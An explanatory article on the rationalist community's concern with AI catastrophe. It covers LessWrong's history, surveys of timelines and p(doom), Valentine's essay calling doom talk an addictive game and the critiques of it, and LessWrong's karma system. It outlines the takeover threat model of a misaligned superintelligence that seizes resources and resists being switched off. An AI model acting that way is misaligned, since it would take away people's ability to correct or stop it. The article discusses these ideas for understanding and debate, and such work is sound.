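# Is the rationalist community's concern with AI catastrophe a social game? Community norms and the sense of urgency

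## Who are the rationalists, and what do they say about AI?

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who want to reason better. It formed in the late 2000s around a handful of blogs, especially the forum LessWrong. Its members study probability theory and the psychology of bias, and try to apply both to their own decisions. Many of them also believe that artificial intelligence may kill everyone, or take control of the future from humans, within their lifetimes. Outsiders now know the community mostly for that belief. Some members and critics say that thrill, status and belonging sustain it more than evidence does, while others reply that the evidence justifies the concern.

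### From a blog to Berkeley

The movement grew out of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI researcher. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its early work concerned "friendly" AI, meaning machines whose goals would be safe for people. Yudkowsky then began to post essays on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and in February 2009 he launched LessWrong as a spin-off. The essays, known as the Sequences, teach that people should hold beliefs with degrees of confidence and adjust them in response to evidence according to the rules of probability. He also wrote a fan fiction novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In a volunteer's 2024 census of LessWrong readers, 22% of respondents said the novel had brought them to the site, more than named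 any other route.

Training people to think and working on AI began as one project. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), a member who joined in 2011 and writes as Valentine recalls that the institute was then so busy with summer fellowships and a rationality camp that it did little research, and that some large donors were losing patience. Splitting off the training would let the institute focus on mathematics, so in 2012 Julia Galef, Anna Salamon and two others founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making.

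MIRI and CFAR are both based in Berkeley, California, and a dense social scene grew up around them. Most of LessWrong's readers live elsewhere. In the 2023 census, 392 of the 475 people who answered a question about visiting the Californian community in person had never done so. "The rationalists" can therefore mean a large, scattered readership or a much smaller group of people who work, live and socialise together, and evidence about one group may not hold for the other.

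Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement whose members ask how to do the most good with their money and careers. Much of its early focus was on global poverty and comparing charities. Rationalists are concerned first with how to think, and they share no single moral programme. The two groups overlap considerably. In the 2024 census, 26% of respondents called themselves effective altruists, 31% answered "sorta", and 43% said no.

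Both movements also have ties to the companies that build AI. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) traces several. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Landau-Taylor writes that OpenAI's founders were explicitly inspired by Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence, and that in 2017 Open Philanthropy, the main effective-altruist funder, directed $30 million to OpenAI. Valentine suspects that CFAR's main effect on the field was to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. Both men write as critics of the community's strategy, and their claims about inspiration are harder to verify than those about donations.

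### The argument for catastrophe

Yudkowsky's essays and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) give the argument at length. In outline it runs like this:

1. Human intelligence is not a ceiling. Machines can in principle come to outthink people in every field, and companies are trying to build such machines.
2. A much more intelligent party gets its way. Humans outcompeted mastodons and Neanderthals, and a superintelligence (a system far beyond the best human minds) would have a similar advantage over humans.
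3. Intelligence does not bring good will with it. A system can be brilliant at reaching a goal whatever the goal is, and nobody yet knows how to give a machine, reliably, the goals that its makers intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem.
4. Most goals, if a powerful system pursues them without regard for people, end badly for people. Humans use land, energy and matter that the system could use, and they may try to switch it off.
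5. Rivalry between companies and between states pushes someone to build the system before anyone has solved the problem, and a large enough failure leaves no second attempt.

People dispute every step. Landau-Taylor splits the argument into six premises of his own and rates them anywhere from "pretty likely but not proven" to "very unlikely but not disproven". If a reader treats the five steps as independent and gives each an 80% chance, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. Defenders can answer that the steps are not independent, and that disaster could happen in other ways, such as a small group of people using obedient AI to seize permanent power.

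The argument also combines three separate claims: that the danger is large, that it is near, and that people can do something about it. Landau-Taylor mostly leaves open how large the danger is. He disputes the other two claims, because he sees no sound basis for any date and expects that a campaign to frighten governments will lead them to fund military AI. Someone who thinks the danger is large and near, but that nothing will help, has more reason for despair than for urgency, which is the judgement that action is needed soon. Action may be needed soon even if the danger is distant, because some remedies may take decades to prepare.

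### Timelines and p(doom)

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. They depend heavily on how the question is worded. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) asked people due to attend for their timelines. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* defined AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than human workers. One respondent said the answer would have been one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs, because robots would take longer.

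Careful forecasters give a range of dates or durations. Scott Alexander, who writes the community's other main blog, Astral Codex Ten, does this in *My AI Opinions*. He estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge work and AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, giving a 25% chance that it is less than one year, 50% that it is less than four and 75% that it is less than ten.

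A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. People often state it without a date or an exact definition, and the definition can change the number several times over. In the discussion beneath the summit survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI-safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also mostly agreed with a guess by his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. His p(doom) is therefore about 35% if doom means that humans lose control, and roughly 9% if it means that everybody dies. Even people who like the term disagree about what it covers. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, run on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom.

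Two people can report the same p(doom) and still disagree about how soon the danger will come. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. Anna is sure that human-level AI will arrive by then, gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2036, and thinks it has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe (1 × 0.25). Ben gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 4% chance by 2036, but he thinks that if it does arrive, the chance of catastrophe is 50% (0.5 × 0.5). The risk from AI that arrives by 2036 is therefore 20% by Anna's estimates (0.8 × 0.25) and 2% by Ben's (0.04 × 0.5). Anna has a reason to rearrange her life now, while Ben could reasonably spend ten years training students.

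People's actual answers also show a fairly loose link between when they expect AGI and how much risk they see. Among the 59 people in the summit survey, those who expected AGI sooner tended to report a higher p(doom), but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in p(doom).

### How the tone changed

Valentine remembers the community of 2011 as hopeful. New meetups were starting around the world, and members thought they might train a generation of unusually sane and competent people who would raise the standard of thinking everywhere, including about AI. He writes that fear of AI and excitement both helped bring people to CFAR's first workshops. The hope faded as it became clear that CFAR could gather impressive people but not produce them, and in his view no shared vision of a good future replaced it.

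Posts about AI meanwhile came to fill much of the forum. The 2023 census asked whether it had been good for the world that LessWrong had become "extremely heavy" in AI alignment content over the previous three years, and the 452 people who replied gave an average of 6.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. By then the community's leading figures had become more pessimistic. Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity" treated humanity's failure as close to certain. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that extinction was the default result of further AI development, and it gave priority to policy and public communication.

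The public campaign reached a wide audience in 2025. In April the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released "AI 2027", a scenario with specific dates in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipe out humanity. In September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at one of the talks that followed, at Harvard in March 2026. The 89 people who completed both questionnaires estimated the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development continues unimpeded. Their median estimate was 50% before the talk and 70% after. They had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote both the book and the paper,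 so the result shows how the case affects willing listeners but is little evidence about the general public.

Forecasts within the community vary, and "AI 2027" is only one of them. A commenter on Valentine's essay objected that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Kokotajlo's own range is very wide. According to a commenter on the summit survey, his January 2026 estimates gave a 10% chance of superintelligence arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of it arriving after 2195.

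### How far members agree

No survey covers the whole community. The 2024 LessWrong census surveyed 279 of the site's readers, all volunteers, around the turn of the year, before "AI 2027" appeared. Their median estimate for the Singularity, when machine intelligence transforms the world beyond recognition, was 2040, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 2032 to 2060. On a question about global catastrophic risk, which covered more than AI, the median answer was 30%, with the middle half between 10% and 65%. Nearly half said they did not belong to the AI alignment community at all.

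The 59 leaders at the 2026 summit are a different sample, closer to effective altruism and to paid work on AI risk.

| Question to the 59 leaders, February 2026 | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

They agreed far more about when AGI will arrive than about how dangerous it will be. Nine of them put the risk at 70% or more. Of the 59, 43 wanted more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power. On average, they wanted slightly less work than at present on takeover by misaligned AI, the subject of the classic argument. Those who expected AGI after 2032 pulled that average down.

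Several commenters objected to the label "leaders". One said that the organisers had picked guests partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, which in his estimate accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. Another listed clusters he thought the label left out, including MIRI's own, the Pause AI movement, academic machine learning and the people around the AI company Anthropic. One of the organisers agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critics did. In any case, people who expect little danger from AI are unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so high estimates from such a group are no surprise. An older poll, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, has the same limitation. Its respondents were 44 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and their median answers to two differently worded questions were 20% and 30%. By contrast,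 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for a 2024 paper and found a median estimate of about 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* cites this figure in a request for newer data.

Answers like these show what people believe, but not why they believe it. Neither joining LessWrong for the company nor reading carefully alone determines whether someone is right about AI. Sincere people with true beliefs can also make matters worse, as Landau-Taylor thinks the community did when it helped inspire OpenAI. Why people engage with AI risk, whether their beliefs about it are true, and whether their response helps are separate questions that need separate evidence.

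## What does it mean to say that talk of AI doom is a game?

The charge that AI doom is a game comes from inside the community. Valentine, a co-founder of CFAR, had by his own account already spent about a decade trying to save the world. He left in 2018, and in 2020 he concluded that he had been using fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug". In November 2022 he posted an essay on LessWrong, "Here's the exit", for people who wanted to stop doing the same. Readers left 178 comments, some grateful and some furious.

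He writes that the reasoning behind the fear "might very well be perfectly correct", and towards the end he repeats that there is a real problem and that something can be done about it. But he complains that most of the talk on LessWrong serves a purpose other than addressing that problem. The general form of the game claim is that members stay engaged with AI risk mainly because of the rewards of taking part, whether or not the risk is real.

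### From private pain to shared alarm

Valentine's account begins with a pain, unrelated to AI, that someone cannot bear to feel. He treats this pain as a form of trauma from which the person learns to keep their attention away. Some people do this with alcohol, which can numb a sense of inadequacy for an evening but doesn't address the cause, so the feeling comes back and they drink again. Valentine thinks that intense abstract thinking can serve the same purpose, and that the habit is hard to break because thinking is always available.

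The distraction never works completely, so some of the dread gets through, and the person attributes it to whatever they are thinking about. If they are thinking about AI, then AI seems to be the source of the dread, and working out what AI will do seems to be the way to relieve it. Valentine even suggests that very intelligent people find runaway machine intelligence so threatening because it resembles their own runaway thoughts.

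A person who senses danger goes into fight-or-flight: the heart pounds, the senses sharpen and the muscles get ready to act. Valentine thinks this arousal powers the fixation and makes the danger feel unquestionably real. His rule for recognising it is that if someone's body is in a state of emergency, but their survival does not depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they are not perceiving reality accurately.

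Everything described so far could happen to a person alone. It becomes a group activity because frightened people frighten each other, and because people repeat the versions of a story that grip them most. Over time the talk can drift towards whatever holds attention, without anyone planning it. Valentine describes Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post as a masterful move that made the game more intense, though he doubts that Yudkowsky meant it as one. He adds that the game works best when the problem looks just barely solvable and major setbacks keep happening.

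People inside the game swing between two states. In one, everything feels epic. Valentine recalls that at CFAR even how to deal with rubbish at workshops seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive, and he often found this thrilling. In the other, he collapsed and thought the task was too big or that he did not matter to it. He regards both as ordinary responses to fight-or-flight energy. His worst period was 2015 and 2016, and he says it took a breakdown, with severe depression and a brush with suicide, to make him stop playing.

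Valentine's way out of the game is to feel the original pain instead of using thought to avoid it. When thoughts about AI come up, the person pauses for a few seconds, notices their breathing and body, and then carries on. He advises small doses and kindness, and warns of something like withdrawal. He also makes the much stronger claim that people cannot meaningfully help with AI until they have done this, and that their efforts before then make matters worse. His example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by a leading effective-altruist donor, which had collapsed that same month. He does not explain how fear of AI, or anything like it, brought the company down.

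### Four claims inside one metaphor

Valentine wanted to reach people in distress, and he told one critic that he did not care about meeting LessWrong's standards of rigour in this piece. To judge whether he is right, one would need separate evidence for each of the four claims in his metaphor.

1. Individual motive: many people who dwell on AI risk do so mainly to escape a feeling with other causes. If that is true, relieving the feeling should reduce their preoccupation even when their estimate of the danger stays the same.
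2. Group reinforcement: members spread and reward alarm, so that people in the group become more frightened than they would on their own. Newcomers should then grow more alarmed the longer they stay, by more than the news about AI can explain.
3. Distorted judgement: the fear changes what people believe, for example by making early dates and bad outcomes look likelier than the evidence warrants. Their forecasts should then miss in one direction.
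4. Useless or harmful action: what frightened people do about AI achieves nothing or increases the danger. Calmer people working on the same problems should do better.

A researcher could take up AI safety out of private dread, join a group that feeds the dread, and still estimate the risk well and invent something useful. Valentine spends most of his essay on motive, where he can draw on his own experience. He offers much less support for his claim about action, the claim he states most harshly.

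One reader suggested testing that claim directly by giving two groups the same research problem, one in "doom mode" and the other in "sober mode", to see which made more progress. The experiment would be worth running, but the results would be hard to interpret. Fear might help people work for a week but ruin them over five years. The experiment would also miss the worst harm Valentine has in mind, which comes from choosing the wrong project, because the experimenter would choose the problem for both groups.

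His rule about minutes has a similar difficulty. A commenter imagined a prisoner in a locked room who will die of thirst in a few days unless he finds a five-digit code. At one attempt a second, trying all 100,000 codes takes nearly 28 hours, and finding the right one takes about 14 hours on average. No single minute determines whether he lives, yet he has good reason to start at once. Another reader replied that a pounding heart would not help him, since the task requires steady problem-solving, not a fight. Given that reply, the rule still works as advice about panic, but it fails as a way of telling whether someone has misjudged the danger, because the prisoner has judged his correctly.

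Behaviour that seems to reveal a hidden motive can have a simpler cause. One reader thought it suspicious that the people most scared of AGI also seem to be the most scared of not developing it. Another doubted that this was true, but pointed out that if it was, a single belief would explain both fears. During the Second World War, anyone who expected nuclear weapons to be enormously powerful had reason both to fear them and to want them first.

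### Who recognised themselves

Several readers said the essay described them. One wished they had read it in 2018, when they were "spiraling really badly". Another said they had brooded over AI strategy for much of their life as a form of escapism, and that being able to stop had been an important step towards progress on the problem. This reader would once have found the essay frightening, because much of their sense of social security depended on being the sort of person who thought about AI constantly. They stopped brooding mostly by becoming more secure in other parts of their life, and only rarely through the introspection that Valentine recommends.

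Another reader said that Valentine's description had a lot in common with how they used to operate, and that his advice would have helped both their wellbeing and their usefulness. They no longer operated that way but still thought AI might kill everyone, so their belief did not depend only on whatever purpose the fear had served for them.

Others did not recognize themselves in it. One wrote that their inner experience was "not even a little" like this, and that they still expected AGI to wipe out humanity. Another much preferred the idea of building new things to preventing disasters, and was disappointed that circumstances did not allow it. A third had worried that they were not frightened enough and suspected that they did not really believe in the danger. When they tried to picture the catastrophe vividly, they felt a calm sadness instead of panic.

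Some accounts support the idea of an inner pain but don't involve a community. One reader realized at age five that they and everyone they loved would die, and spent years distracting themselves from the thought, with no group around them and no sense of anything epic. Another knew two people whose fear about the environment kept escalating. This reader suspected that both had ordinary anxiety or panic attacks, and that they didn't see a doctor because the state of the planet seemed a respectable explanation. If that is common among people who fear AI, treating their anxiety might help them much more than changing LessWrong would.

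Valentine told readers who did not recognise themselves in the essay that he had not written it for them. This makes the essay more plausible but its charge much weaker. He had also written that facing up to AI risk "isn't what LW is actually about". That claim is about the whole forum, so it cannot rest only on the readers his description fits.

One reader asked Valentine for a list of perhaps a dozen signs that distinguish people in the fear game from everybody else, so that members could check themselves and someone could count the results. Another suggested starting with people CFAR's Anna Salamon had described in an earlier post, who had lost the ability to rest or enjoy time with friends once they took the arguments about AI seriously. Those signs would identify people in distress, but they would not show whether the distress led to the preoccupation with AI or followed from it. Valentine's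 account depends on the distress having led to the preoccupation.

### Objections to the diagnosis

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay, including that fear often leads to bad decisions, that many rationalists live in a state of emergency that harms their long-term thinking, and that attention to the body can help. He objected to the binary choice between leaving the game and staying in it, or between being sober and being drunk. He thought most of the good work in history came from people who were still partway through sorting out their emotions. He also noticed that "heal your trauma first" has the same form as "control everything that might affect AI", since following either means giving one consideration your full attention. Another reader added that people can get lost in working on their trauma just as they can in working on AI, and had seen it happen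 to friends.

Valentine answered that he did not expect anyone to be fully healed before starting work. He meant that a person with this problem had to see through it first, or at least learn to notice it and keep it from determining what they do. Ngo disagreed with this narrower claim too, because he thought it was still all or nothing. Their remaining disagreement is factual. Ngo thinks people can do useful work while gradually learning to notice when fear is driving them, and Valentine thinks that until they notice, everything they do will partly serve as a distraction.

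Ngo thought that rationalists spend far too much time on high-level strategy, where there is always one more thing to track, and recommended that they pick a few concrete areas and make progress there. Someone could take that advice without accepting any theory about trauma.

The most serious complaint was that Valentine had treated disagreement as a symptom. He opens by predicting that people will pick apart any attempt to name the game so that they can go on ignoring it. Later he says that the need to ask about the real AI problem comes from the addiction. He tells readers who look inward and find no hidden fear that the mind often goes blank at that point. In a long critique, one reader called this a general-purpose system for dismissing contrary evidence. Another observed that one could equally tell a baseball fan that he is addicted to the suffering and that his protests prove it.

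Valentine's argument is flawed because it counts both agreement and denial as confirmation, so neither can test it. He may still be right about the people he has in mind, since people do sometimes deny real problems, as some alcoholics do. But a doctor who doubts a patient's denial of heavy drinking can order a blood test, and Valentine offers no equivalent. Several critics suspected him of the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people's minds work like one's own. They thought he had discovered a mistake in his own thinking and then wrongly attributed it to others.

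Valentine's style made the essay's reception worse. Some readers found it hypnotic or manipulative, and one stopped reading because it left them highly agitated and helpless. This reader's own practice was already close to Valentine's, since they limited how much they engaged with AI risk and worked on their trauma. But they thought he was frightening people into a new set of rigid rules, with the same message that they could not trust themselves. Valentine said that careful, qualified language pushes some people back into the thinking they need to escape, and he compared his style to speaking Spanish with a Mexican shop assistant. In a later reply to the long critique, he said he had been taking the objections seriously, but he rejected its account of his intentions.

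### A checkpoint in 2028

In June 2025 Valentine tried again, more cautiously, with *Consider chilling out in 2028*, which asked the community to reconsider its focus on doom if January 2028 arrived and the situation still felt much the same. A friend had compared the talk of AI danger to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which several notes rise together. Each note fades out near the top of its range as another fades in at the bottom, so the pitch seems to rise forever even though the sounds are only looping. Valentine suspected that the community's alarm worked the same way, with AGI always just around the corner and the danger always greater than last year.

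Valentine also offered a new explanation. A person may have suffered distress in infancy, before they had words or concepts for it. Part of them still wants somebody to pick them up, and it can cry only by making the whole world look horrifying. When friends agree that the world is horrifying, this part feels heard but not comforted, so it cries louder. In a room full of such people, everyone confirms everyone else's horror without giving them the comfort they need. Valentine said he was not sure whether this happened on LessWrong, and that people confident in their view of AI could reasonably ignore an idea so hard to disprove.

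He was more confident in his criticism of the community's strategy. For about two decades, he argued, it had tried to frighten people into giving money, joining the research or frightening others. He thought fear was useful in an immediate danger such as a house fire, but that in a slow one it exhausted people without getting them out. He blamed the strategy for much of the bad conduct he had seen, such as deceit about what projects were for and contempt for outsiders, and admitted that his own conduct had not been faultless.

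Valentine called the proposal a kind of collective stop-loss order, after an investor's instruction to a broker to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The investor sets the price in advance because once the share has fallen, they will be tempted to find reasons to hold on. The proposal lacked an equivalent of the share's public price, because Valentine had no measure of how dire things felt. He asked readers to help him find one.

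Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that even fairly short timelines mostly point to the 2030s. He thought stopping to reassess in 2028 made no sense under roughly 80% of the forecasts people had registered, because few of the forecasters expected anything terrible by then. Valentine said he had not known this, since nearly everything he heard was about AGI within a few years. He conceded that it was much harder than he had assumed to find a date that people would collectively take seriously.

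His mistake was understandable because, as another commenter pointed out, the forecasts with the earliest dates had their own websites, animations and videos, so an outsider would naturally take them for the consensus. Habryka agreed that the coverage leaned towards very short timelines but partly defended this, arguing that if AI might arrive soon, a sensible society has to prepare for that possibility now but can prepare for later dates later. Someone who replied to him accepted this reasoning but doubted that it explained the coverage people were seeing. Alarming forecasts spread because they are alarming, the person argued, and it would be a coincidence if that gave them exactly the share of attention that good planning requires.

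Valentine also wondered whether "AI 2027" used a date its team believed or one chosen to scare people. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that he had believed the timeline was that short. He now gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, whereas a year before he would have named a date about a year earlier. He also noted that a footnote on the scenario's front page had given the team's median dates as somewhat later than 2027.

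Choosing a better date would not have fixed the checkpoint. One commenter explained that an uneventful 2028 would be some evidence that AI will take longer, but very little evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it comes. Another said that their models of "AI doom" and "AI fizzle" made many of the same predictions for the next few years. Valentine replied that he was instead asking what people should expect to observe if emotional distress accounts for the amount of talk about doom. One sign would be that predicted dates keep getting pushed back, but he called this sign slow and noisy.

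A listener can expose the Shepard tone's illusion by following a single note, and an observer can check AI forecasts in a similar way by following a single person's dates. If someone said "ten years away" in 2015 and says it again in 2025, their predicted date has moved back ten years in ten years. A different commenter estimated in the mid-2000s that superintelligence would arrive between 2035 and 2045, moved away from that by about 2018 because nothing like ChatGPT existed yet, and returned to roughly 2035 after such systems appeared. That date is now about twenty years closer, so one would expect their sense of urgency to rise. Kokotajlo's date had slipped by a year over one year, so by his estimate the wait had not shortened.

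Single statements are harder to judge. One participant, who works with language models professionally, thought a single breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI, but declined to describe it in case someone built it. Valentine said he could not tell an honest report from an idea that spreads because it frightens people. He had heard "one clever idea away" for as long as he had been in the community. Someone else noted that a person who guessed "two insights away" in 2010 and "one" today might have been right both times. The first participant had at least written down specific predictions and stored them, which would let others check the claim later.

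The most promising test came from a commenter who thought the evidence was already there. The test compares how much attention a subject gets with how useful it is and how emotionally charged it is. Forecasting when AGI will arrive has some value for planning, but it matters far more to people drawn to stories of doom. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, is central to the technical problem but gives little emotional satisfaction. Valentine's view gains support if a group spends more time on timelines than their usefulness justifies, and loses support if the group spends its time on interpretability. The commenter's impression was that both kinds of people exist, and that the emotionally driven ones are probably the majority.

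That last estimate was a guess, and the test requires agreement on what is useful, which people in this field do not have. Habryka's argument for attending to early dates shows how the same behaviour can look strategic to one observer and emotional to another. Still, someone could ask independent experts to rate the topics for usefulness and other readers to rate them for emotional pull, then see which rating better predicts where people's attention goes. That would test the claim without treating anyone's denial as evidence for it.

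### Chess, emergency medicine and QAnon

When Valentine used the word "game," he was picturing a virtual world, like the one in the film *The Matrix*, that people first enter for fun and then forget they have entered. He told a reader he had forgotten that the word has a technical sense on LessWrong, from game theory, where it covers any situation in which the outcome depends on the choices of several parties. Other writers' definitions of a game differ on whether the players know they are playing and whether anything real can be at stake. Three cases help to separate these definitions.

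The first is a club chess player. The second is an emergency doctor who loves the speed and difficulty of her work and feels flat on quiet shifts. The third is a follower of QAnon, the conspiracy theory that began in October 2017 when an anonymous poster on the message board 4chan announced that Hillary Clinton was about to be arrested. The poster, known as Q, then published cryptic hints about a secret war between Donald Trump and a ring of powerful child abusers, and followers worked together to decode them.

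The game designer Reed Berkowitz compared QAnon to an alternate-reality game in "A Game Designer's Analysis of QAnon" (2020). In such games, designers hide clues in websites, phone messages and physical places, and players work together to solve the puzzle. Berkowitz recalls that players searching a basement in one of his games mistook scraps of wood on the floor for an arrow and began to examine the blank wall it pointed at. A designer can steer players back to the real clue, but he argued that QAnon has no real clue, so its followers find patterns in noise and enjoy the thrill of discovery each time.

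The strictest definition comes from the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978) as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but accepts the rule about clubs because without it there would be no golf. Chess also fits this definition well, but the emergency doctor's work does not, because she would use a pill that restarted hearts even if it took away the part of the job she likes best. The QAnon follower does not fit either, because he thinks the obstacles are real, and nor do people who worry about AI, because they did not make alignment difficult in order to have something to overcome. Valentine describes a player who has forgotten that he is playing, but such a player has not knowingly accepted any rules.

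In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "striving play", in which people take up a goal for the sake of the struggle to reach it. A useful way to distinguish this from ordinary striving is to ask what a person would do if the struggle became unnecessary. A doctor might feel some regret about a pill that made her struggle against a disease unnecessary, but she would prescribe it. Someone who needed the struggle more than the result would find reasons to distrust the pill. People who fear AI face a similar test when they encounter good news about alignment, and how they examine the news reveals more than whether it disappoints them.

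To explain why some games absorb people and others bore them, the sociologist Erving Goffman pointed in "Fun in Games" (1961) to an uncertain outcome and the chance to display qualities that the company admires. His account fits Valentine's description of a problem that always looks barely solvable, and it fits a forum whose members admire cleverness. But it also fits the other three cases, since the chess player, the doctor and the QAnon follower can each lose track of time. Absorption helps explain why people stay with a subject, but it doesn't show whether they are right about it. The doctor's patient is in cardiac arrest whether or not she enjoys treating him, and QAnon was false because the arrests never came and the ring did not exist, however much its followers enjoyed it.

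The parallel with QAnon therefore shows less than it might seem to. Both groups offer a vast secret or neglected danger, endless material to interpret and the company of others who understand. But Q's followers interpreted hints from an anonymous source, while people who fear AI can point to companies that are trying to build superhuman systems and to signed arguments that opponents can answer. Those arguments may still be wrong, but people who believe them have better ways to find out than Q's followers had.

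The psychiatrist Eric Berne used "game" in a sense closer to Valentine's. In *Games People Play* (1964), a game is a repeated series of exchanges that seem to have one purpose but deliver a hidden payoff, usually without the players' full awareness. In the game he called "Why Don't You – Yes But", someone describes a problem, friends suggest solutions, and the person rejects each one until the friends give up. The person seems to be asking for help, but the payoff comes from showing that nobody can give it. In another, "Ain't It Awful", people trade complaints and find comfort in the exchange. In both games the problem can be real, so Berne's sense suits a charge that leaves open whether AI is dangerous.

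However, hidden payoffs are easy to allege, and Berne's definition has the same weakness as Valentine's first essay. People who face a hard problem will also rightly reject most of the solutions others suggest. To distinguish them from people playing a game, an observer would have to look at the reasons they give and whether they ever pursue a promising proposal.

Nguyen's idea of value capture is easier to check because the payoff is visible. "Value Capture" (2024) describes people who start with rich and subtle values, encounter a simplified version of them, usually a number, and let it take over. Someone takes up walking for their health, buys a step counter, and ends up walking on an injured foot to reach the day's total. The chess player avoids this as long as he stops caring about checkmate when the game is over. The doctor is at risk if her hospital ranks her by how quickly patients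 leave and she starts to send them home too soon, even though they are still ill and she may still believe that she is serving them.

With AI risk, the rich goal is to make a good future more likely. Karma, the score that LessWrong readers give to posts and comments, could displace that goal, and so could how alarmed a person is. One commenter on "Here's the exit" described friends who proclaimed the end of the world whenever a company released a new model, each trying to seem more worried than the last to show that they were cleverer and better at spotting threats to the group. If that is accurate, being the most worried has become the score. This explanation doesn't require that any of them had an unhappy infancy or is lying.

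The sense of "game" that remains combines Berne's hidden payoff with Nguyen's substitute goal. People are playing a game with AI risk to the extent that the rewards of taking part determine what they say and do when reducing the danger would require something else. The same person can do this in one conversation and not in the next. Observers can detect it only when the rewards conflict with the useful action, for example when a member has to decide whether to publish a reassuring result, or whether to spend six months on technical work that few people will ever discuss.

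## Does the community reward alarm?

LessWrong publishes the scores of its posts, so outsiders can partly check what its readers reward. Money, attention and reputation are harder to measure, and they encourage alarm in some cases and discourage it in others.

### How LessWrong decides what people see

LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down. In its user guide, the site asks them to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of, which is different from asking whether a post is true. The votes add up to the post's karma, and a member's karma is the total for everything they have written.

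Clicking the vote button casts a normal vote, and holding it down casts a strong one. Both count for more as the voter's karma rises, according to a table by jimrandomh, one of the site's developers.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

This is meant to give more influence to people who have earned the community's trust. But they earned it by writing what earlier voters liked, so if those voters favored alarm, the system would help preserve that preference. The Effective Altruism Forum has a similar system, and *Revisiting the karma system* raises the worry that concentrated voting power there makes groupthink worse. The steep scale limits the problem, because a member's karma has to grow fifty-fold, from 10,000 to 500,000, to raise a strong vote from 9 points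 to 16.

LessWrong's front page weighs a post's karma against its age, using a formula borrowed from Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The formula divides a post's points by a power of its age. If that power were 1.5, a post four times as old as another would need eight times the karma to hold the same place. A post that excites people within hours therefore stays in view while more of them vote, while one that takes a week to digest may sink before its most careful readers have finished it. This helps alarming news, but also jokes and good news.

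The moderators' choices should discourage alarm. They put a post on the front page only if it is broadly relevant, likely to stay interesting, and written to explain rather than persuade. A frightened reaction to a new model release ought to fail at least one of these tests. Posts that fail stay on the site as "personal blogposts", which the default list of latest posts leaves out. The moderators also pick about three front-page posts a week to feature, or "curate". In January 2025 they were emailing these to more than 30,000 subscribers, and over half typically opened the email. Donations pay for the site, so it does not need to keep people scrolling to earn advertising revenue.

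In mid-2022 the developers added a separate agreement vote to comments. A reader can now mark a comment as worth reading but wrong, which makes it easier for a dissenter to earn karma. The two scores still overlap in practice, and one user defended this, saying he wants to recommend comments more when he agrees with them. Posts did not get the second vote, so a post's karma still mixes how good and important readers think it is with whether they agree with its conclusion.

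### Do pessimistic posts score higher?

*So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (2022), by a member of the LessWrong team, counts posts under the site's six main topic labels. In 2021, none of the six covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022, the number of AI posts rose sharply while the other topics held steady, and much of the time the front page was almost entirely about AI. The count included every post with a score of zero or more. AI's share was even larger among higher-scoring posts, so readers were giving AI posts more karma than other posts.

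That result is about subject, not tone, because a technical experiment and a prediction of extinction carry the same label. The timing doesn't separate the two either, because Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" appeared that April along with two striking AI systems, Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. New training programmes for safety researchers were also beginning to produce people who wrote about AI for a living.

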